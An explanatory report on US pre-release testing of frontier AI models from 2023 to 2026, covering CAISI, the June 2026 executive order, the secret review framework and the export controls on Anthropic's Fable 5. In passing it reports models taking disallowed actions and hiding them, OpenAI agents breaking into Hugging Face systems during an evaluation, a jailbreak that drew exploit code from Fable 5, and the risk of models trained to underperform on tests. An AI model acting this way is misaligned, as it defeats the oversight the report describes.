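# Testing frontier AI models before release: the White House process of 2026 and the laws that require evaluation

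## What pre-deployment evaluation is and how it reached the White House

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to outside users. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens. They also look for weak safeguards and for unwanted behaviour by the model itself. The practice mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models.

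The word "frontier" has no fixed boundary, so each government or company that uses it has to set one. One way is to compare models with the state of the art. The testing commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in July 2023 applied to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase highlighted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS (2023)). Another way is to set a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. A definition based on the state of the art adjusts automatically as models improve, though people can disagree about which models it covers at a given time. A numerical threshold is easy to check but stays the same until someone amends it.

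### When testing happens and what it measures

Testing can begin before training ends. Developers save copies of a model, known as snapshots, at intervals during training and can test each one to see which abilities are growing. They can test again before their own staff start to use the model, since a model that writes and runs code inside a company could damage the company's systems even if no outsider has access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour internal review, the company's first of this kind, which it held before opening an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026.

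A developer can test again before it gives access to trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model early, mainly so that they can find and repair software weaknesses. Most people take pre-deployment testing to mean tests before public release, but tests are also needed after release. If a developer retrains a released model, loosens its filters or connects it to new tools, the old results may no longer hold.

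Three kinds of test are used at all these stages. One is the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do at its best. Testers usually run it on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests (Anthropic calls this "helpful-only"), because refusals would hide what the model can do. In one test, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the help of Mythos Preview, then assessed whether the plans were feasible. Every plan had critical shortcomings.

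A safeguards evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing a model's abilities. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to screen conversations for weapons-related content in real time. It tests the classifiers with a bug bounty on its generally available models, paying outsiders who find a way past the filters.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model stays within its instructions and authorised scope when it could do otherwise. A tester might give the model a hard task and a forbidden shortcut, such as a password it has no permission to use, and see whether it takes the shortcut. Anthropic reported rare instances of its models taking clearly disallowed actions, and even rarer instances in which a model seemed to conceal what it had done.

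A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every measure it had, but still withheld it from the public because of what attackers could do with it.

All of these tests examine a model, whereas an external audit examines the company. An outside party checks whether the company has the controls and tests it claims to have, and whether they work. An auditor could therefore approve a company whose model is dangerous, as long as the company ran its tests and acted on the results as it said it would.

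Licensing goes further than either, because an authority can refuse to let a developer release a model. The developer needs permission first, as a drug company in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss whether an "FDA-style" regime for frontier models is inevitable. A release condition is a milder binding rule that forbids release until a specified test, review or filing is complete. If the condition is only a filing, the developer can meet it without any official judging the model safe.

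Arrangements that all go by the name of "testing" can thus differ a great deal in substance. Six questions bring the differences out:

1. Which models does the arrangement cover? The threshold may be an amount of computing power, the developer's revenue or a measured capability.
2. Which risks do the tests address? A model that passes every biological test may still be an expert burglar of computer networks.
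3. Who runs the tests? It may be the developer, a government body or an outside firm, and a developer that tests its own product has an interest in the answer.
4. What access do the testers get, and for how long? Some trials take weeks. Anthropic ran its slower biological trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview for this reason, and relied on quicker automated tests to show that the earlier copy had abilities comparable to the final one.
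5. What does a bad result trigger? The possibilities run from nothing at all, through a report or a stronger filter, to a ban on release.
6. What does the developer or the tester publish?

### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

The federal government first addressed these questions through voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden gathered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, covering risks that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Within days, the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI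 Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the testing commitment named no common series of tests or benchmarks. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise and produce results that nobody could compare. The fact sheet also attached no consequence to a bad result.

Three months later Biden turned part of this into a legal duty. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

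- helping non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted it with safeguards against these uses. What counted was the underlying capability.

Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, usually by people using an adversary's methods. Until the Secretary set new criteria, the requirement applied to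 any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for biology was lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a far smaller size, which makes computing power an imperfect measure of risk.

Section 4.2 required a developer with alarming results to report them and describe what it had done in response, but did not require an official to approve the model before release.

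The US government gained its own testers in February 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute opened (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). By late 2024, the United States therefore had a binding requirement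 to report test results, but only voluntary arrangements for officials to run tests themselves.

President Donald Trump ended the binding half when he revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The institute survived under a new name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), a press release of 3 June, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in under the guise of national security, and he gave CAISI the added job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

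Much of the testing work carried over despite the new rhetoric. The U.S. Department of Commerce still wanted voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. But CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits evasion of human control, which the 2023 order had named.

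### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker enter or disable a system. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it simply by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video, that automated testing tools had missed despite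 running the faulty line of code five million times. In the core of the Linux operating system, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement.

The model's ability to find flaws was a concern, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, says they were most concerned about its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The same skill helps defenders, who can repair a flaw once someone has shown that it matters. But repairs take time, and a general release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day.

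Anthropic therefore gave defenders access first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for it. The company planned to widen access to models of this class only once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test those safeguards first on a less risky model. By October 2026 it was offering its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through a three-tier access programme.

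Anthropic made the decision itself. It stated in the system card that even its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, had not required it to hold the model back.

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motive. Gizmodo reported the complaint that warnings about a model's dangers also advertise its power, and noted that OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there. The independent developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". A company can profit from a warning that is true, and evidence from outside Anthropic supported this one. Software maintainers had real flaws to patch. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the UK AI Security Institute,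 a government testing body, found the model stronger at cyber tasks than its predecessors, though unable to attack hardened networks reliably.

A private company, rather than the US government, had decided who would get the first chance to repair software that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on. A rival with an equally capable model could have decided differently, and Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less interested in deploying them safely. Anthropic had discussed the model with federal officials, but relations were poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though a federal court put that designation on hold. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that the administration had made no comment on Project Glasswing by the day after the announcement.

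Within weeks the administration was intervening. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the commentator thezvi, says that Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos Preview, but the White House refused, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis for the refusal was unclear. It also discusses a New York Times report that officials were considering a government review of new models before release. The account is second-hand and openly opinionated, but it identifies a real problem. Without written rules, developers cannot plan for such decisions, and companies with good connections may get more favorable ones.

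CAISI was the obvious body to run a more regular process. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The tests informed the government, but a developer could not fail one, and thezvi remarked that no consequences had so far followed from them.

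It was doubtful that the White House could make vetting compulsory without Congress. In early May, Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to do so. One of them, Dean Ball, had advised the Trump White House on AI. He and Kevin Frazier had proposed a voluntary process, run through CAISI, in which officials would "kick the tires" of a new model. Jessica Tillipman, whose comments thezvi reproduces, thought the government might not need a statute, because it could make cooperation with testing a condition of selling to federal agencies. But Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's contract terms and remained a leading developer, which suggests that the threat of losing federal business works only on companies that value the business more than the point in dispute.

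Anthropic eventually widened access, adding about 150 partners to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). The expansion followed several weeks of work with the existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Also on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework. Under the framework, willing developers would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

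## The June 2026 executive order and the White House meeting of 4 August

Trump had planned to sign the order twelve days earlier. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Lawfare, 2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

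### How the order was made

Most of what is known about the cancellation comes from unnamed people. They agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, called Trump and urged him not to sign. Sacks had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until he stepped down in late March, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Axios' sources said. Both men run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial stake in the order. OpenAI, however, supported it, according to a source in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

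Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could effectively become a licensing regime, which would slow American developers and let China overtake them. If large customers came to insist on reviewed models, or if Congress later wrote the scheme into law, developers could no longer easily skip the review and would in practice need the government's approval.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that this could happen, and they listed other drawbacks. A developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Officials who help choose which organisations get early access can favour some over others, and those left out may be less ready for new kinds of attack. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the order worth signing. They argued that without it, officials would keep seeking access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and that after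 a major cyberattack using an AI model, a White House under pressure would improvise much harsher rules. Their argument soon gained some support in June when the government, before the new framework existed, used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market.

The length of the review was also disputed. A leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, so 90-day reviews would have overlapped. An industry source told Axios of another concern: a developer might be unable to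 share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests while the US government had it.

The same source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws when other agencies normally do that work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest the reason may be the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who reportedly belonged to the faction that wanted Trump to sign. Trump's political base also pressed him to act. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures urged him to go further and make testing mandatory.

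Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to two officials quoted in the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump approved a revised text on the night of Monday 1 June and signed it the next day. BGR found two notable differences from the draft. The revised text cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as the industry's "latest victory". The industry won a shorter delay, but the revision did nothing new to address the fear of licensing, because the draft already contained a clause disclaiming any intention to require licences.

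### What Section 3 provides

The June order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long in the Federal Register. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. Section 2 orders agencies to protect their networks and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

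The testing of frontier models comes under Section 3, which gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process:

- the Treasury;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks.

They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, does not appear in the text.

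Under Section 3(a), the agencies must build a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase follows a reference to the threshold, so it could mean the choice of threshold, the decision that a particular model has passed it, or both.

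The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know the threshold and cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. Under the 2023 order, a developer could check its model against a published computing threshold.

Section 3(b) told the agencies to design a voluntary framework together with developers. It was to let a developer do three things, which would normally happen in this order:

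1. While a model is still under development, the developer can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework must set terms for this access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection of intellectual property and precautions against insiders who might misuse or steal the model.
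3. The developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners that will have the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a trusted partner, give criteria for choosing one or settle what happens if the developer and the government disagree. Operators of critical infrastructure might benefit, because Section 2 directs CISA to help them gain access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

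Section 3 also does not specify which tests officials should run during the 30 days, what should happen if they find something alarming, or whether anyone should publish the results. Like CAISI's earlier agreements, it sets no pass-or-fail test for developers.

Section 3(c) answers the critics by providing that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but not from using powers they hold under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore overstated the protection when they described the draft, which had the same clause, as explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer cannot rely on the order to sue if it believes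 the NSA has wrongly designated its model or officials have mishandled its secrets.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government would have models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the press reported that the period came before public release, including Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, a report for Fortune, and the account of the signing on the University of Georgia's site. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported the timing correctly on the day of the signing, as did BGR.

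The government gets the model first, then trusted partners, and then the public, if at all. The order limits only the length of the first stage, so a developer could leave a model with its partners for a week or for half a year before general release.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference. Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026 and had no date for a general release. Under the June order, the government's window could have opened no earlier than 8 March and would have closed on 7 April. Under the press's version, the window would have opened only when Anthropic was about to offer the model to everyone, after dozens of outside organisations had been using it for weeks or months.

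The order also sets no minimum for the period of "up to 30 days", so a developer that handed over its model for one day would still be within the order's terms. Whether officials could learn much in a day depends on how many of its own results the developer has already shared, and the order does not require it to share any.

### The cyber-only threshold

Under Section 3(a), only cyber capability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order also does not mention evasion of human control, which Biden's order did. Biological and chemical risks remain within CAISI's remit, so officials may still test for them if a developer has an agreement with CAISI, but such agreements are separate from the order.

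There are practical reasons for starting with cyber. Mythos Preview had just shown what such a model could do, two of the three lead agencies have deep expertise in computer security, and a tester can check objectively whether a model has broken into a system. But a capability evaluation does not show whether a model will break in without permission. That question became urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

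### The meeting of 4 August

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official also confirmed to CBS News that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The administration confirmed little else, and the rest of the public record is the June order and what people familiar with the talks told reporters.

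The White House held the meetings at staff level on Tuesday 4 August, according to sources cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). No report identifies the office that called them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), another Fortune report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Forlini's sources add Microsoft and various smaller companies. However, one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. If both accounts are right, some companies went to the White House that day without hearing what was in the framework.

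Reports also differ on how much the leading developers already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft. But on the morning of the meeting, Semafor reported that all three, along with Meta, had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be true if officials changed the draft after receiving the feedback. Forlini was unsure whether the text under discussion was final, although the official had said it was complete.

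It is also unclear whether any company agreed to take part. Nolan writes that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. A company may well have agreed at the meeting without a public announcement. Outsiders, however, have no list of the companies that agreed and no document they could use to hold them to it.

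### What sources said about the framework

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The White House has not confirmed their account, which the table compares with the published order.

| | June order (published text) | August framework (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
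| Who decides | Director of the NSA makes the determination | Various officials conduct the review, with no single lead agency |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | 30-day review, with models as close as possible to public release |
| Security | Requirements left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
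| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The order defines a covered model by a technical test of one capability, while the reported definition depends on two vague phrases and on how the developer distributes its model. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order, or it could be shorthand for the cyber threshold. Only the unpublished text could show which reading is correct.

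An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Excluding these models leaves a large gap, because testing before release matters more for them than for closed models. A developer can restrict a closed model if someone finds a danger after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American process would have had little power over them anyway.

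Exclusion spares American companies that work with open weights a possible delay and could help them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Nolan found that these companies did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The advice to submit models close to launch is also a compromise. A nearly finished model lets testers assess the released version more accurately than an early snapshot does, but it leaves the developer little time to correct a fault. Under the order's sequence, if officials receive a model shortly before its public release and take the full 30 days, trusted partners may also have very little time to repair their software before everyone else gets the model.

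The Axios report does not specify which employees' access would be limited. Nolan took the limit to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use the model while the government had it. That would be a significant step, because earlier proposals for oversight often ignored companies' internal use of their unreleased models. But the limit could also refer to government staff, since the order's concern with insider risk would apply equally to them.

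The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from both left and right was calling for its release. Coverage up to early December contains no sign that the White House has published it since. A White House statement of 3 December, carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concerns the Accord that six companies signed in September, which is a separate document.

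### The argument over secrecy

The June order classifies the benchmarking process. It neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it, so the administration itself decided to withhold the framework. The case for classifying the benchmarking process does not apply to that decision. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

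There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A detailed test of how well a model can attack a power grid is partly a guide to attacking one, and it may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Publication would also spoil the tests, because a developer could train its model on the tasks, or train it to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. Even Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a hostile commentary, accepts that some details should stay hidden from attackers.

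The benefit of withholding the definition of a covered model or the names of the reviewing agencies is less clear. The same commentary argues that the government could redact the sensitive parts and publish the rest. An evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, and people cannot judge that opinion without knowing who gave it and on what basis. Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism, whether officials clear a model or hold it back. The best defence of the White House's position is that publishing the rules on storage and access could help a thief, but that supports withholding only those passages.

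Critics who disagree about regulation share this complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the secrecy "baffling". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted the arrangement run by a civilian agency that the public could question.

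Thierer's charge goes further than the evidence, because nothing in the order or the leaks requires a developer to take part or wait for approval. But secrecy makes the charge hard to rebut and gives an advantage to companies that have seen the rules. They can plan a release around the review, while a smaller developer has to guess whether the review applies to it. Some developers may have been left out deliberately, since sources told Axios that companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. A company that is catching up still needs to know when the framework will apply to it.

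The framework has also been criticised for its scope. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, relays the complaint that the leaked contents do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The complaint is fair to the order's cyber-only benchmark but less certain for the framework, whose reference to national security risks may extend beyond cyber.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

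Most critics asked for the benchmarks to be published, but on 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, proposed changes that would leave them classified. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who wrote the proposals, objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

She proposes that the Defense Department designate some of its federally funded research and development centres as additional assessors. These are research organisations that work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict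 outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, though she considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under contract. Time could be the greater difficulty if the assessor has to finish within a 30-day window. To meet her own objection, the centres would also need more than independence from developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres, so they would be checking their sponsor's work. They could catch technical errors, but they would be poorly placed to challenge a decision the department wanted.

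Her second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which suggests that an organisation would qualify by the work it does, such as running a water system or maintaining widely used software. This would be simpler to adopt than the first proposal because it would require no new institution and disclose nothing about the benchmarks. A hospital or utility that officials had not selected could also see which condition it had failed to meet.

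## How releases were held back in June and July 2026

While federal agencies were still designing the framework, the government intervened in two releases. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any intention to require licences. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because White House officials had asked it to.

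### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

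Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a narrower way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report.

Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

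Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

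### The legal power behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send to tell a single company, privately, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

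Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

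Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for restricting every foreign person on those grounds, whatever their country or purpose.

Export law can apply inside the United States. Its "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, because someone who has them can run the model. But people who use Fable send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

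Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

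The government could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as a release either.

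Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that a model's explanation of how to build a hacking tool might count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. He considered the government's legal position plausible overall but doubted that this argument could justify blocking all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

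On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

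### How access returned

Anthropic tried to show that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. It ran the same tasks on less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to prevent that particular attack. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but government testers could repeat the comparison.

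It also worked with the government to train a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it caused Fable 5 to block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside the testers, report significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A source told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that such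 a scale might have prevented the export controls, because companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

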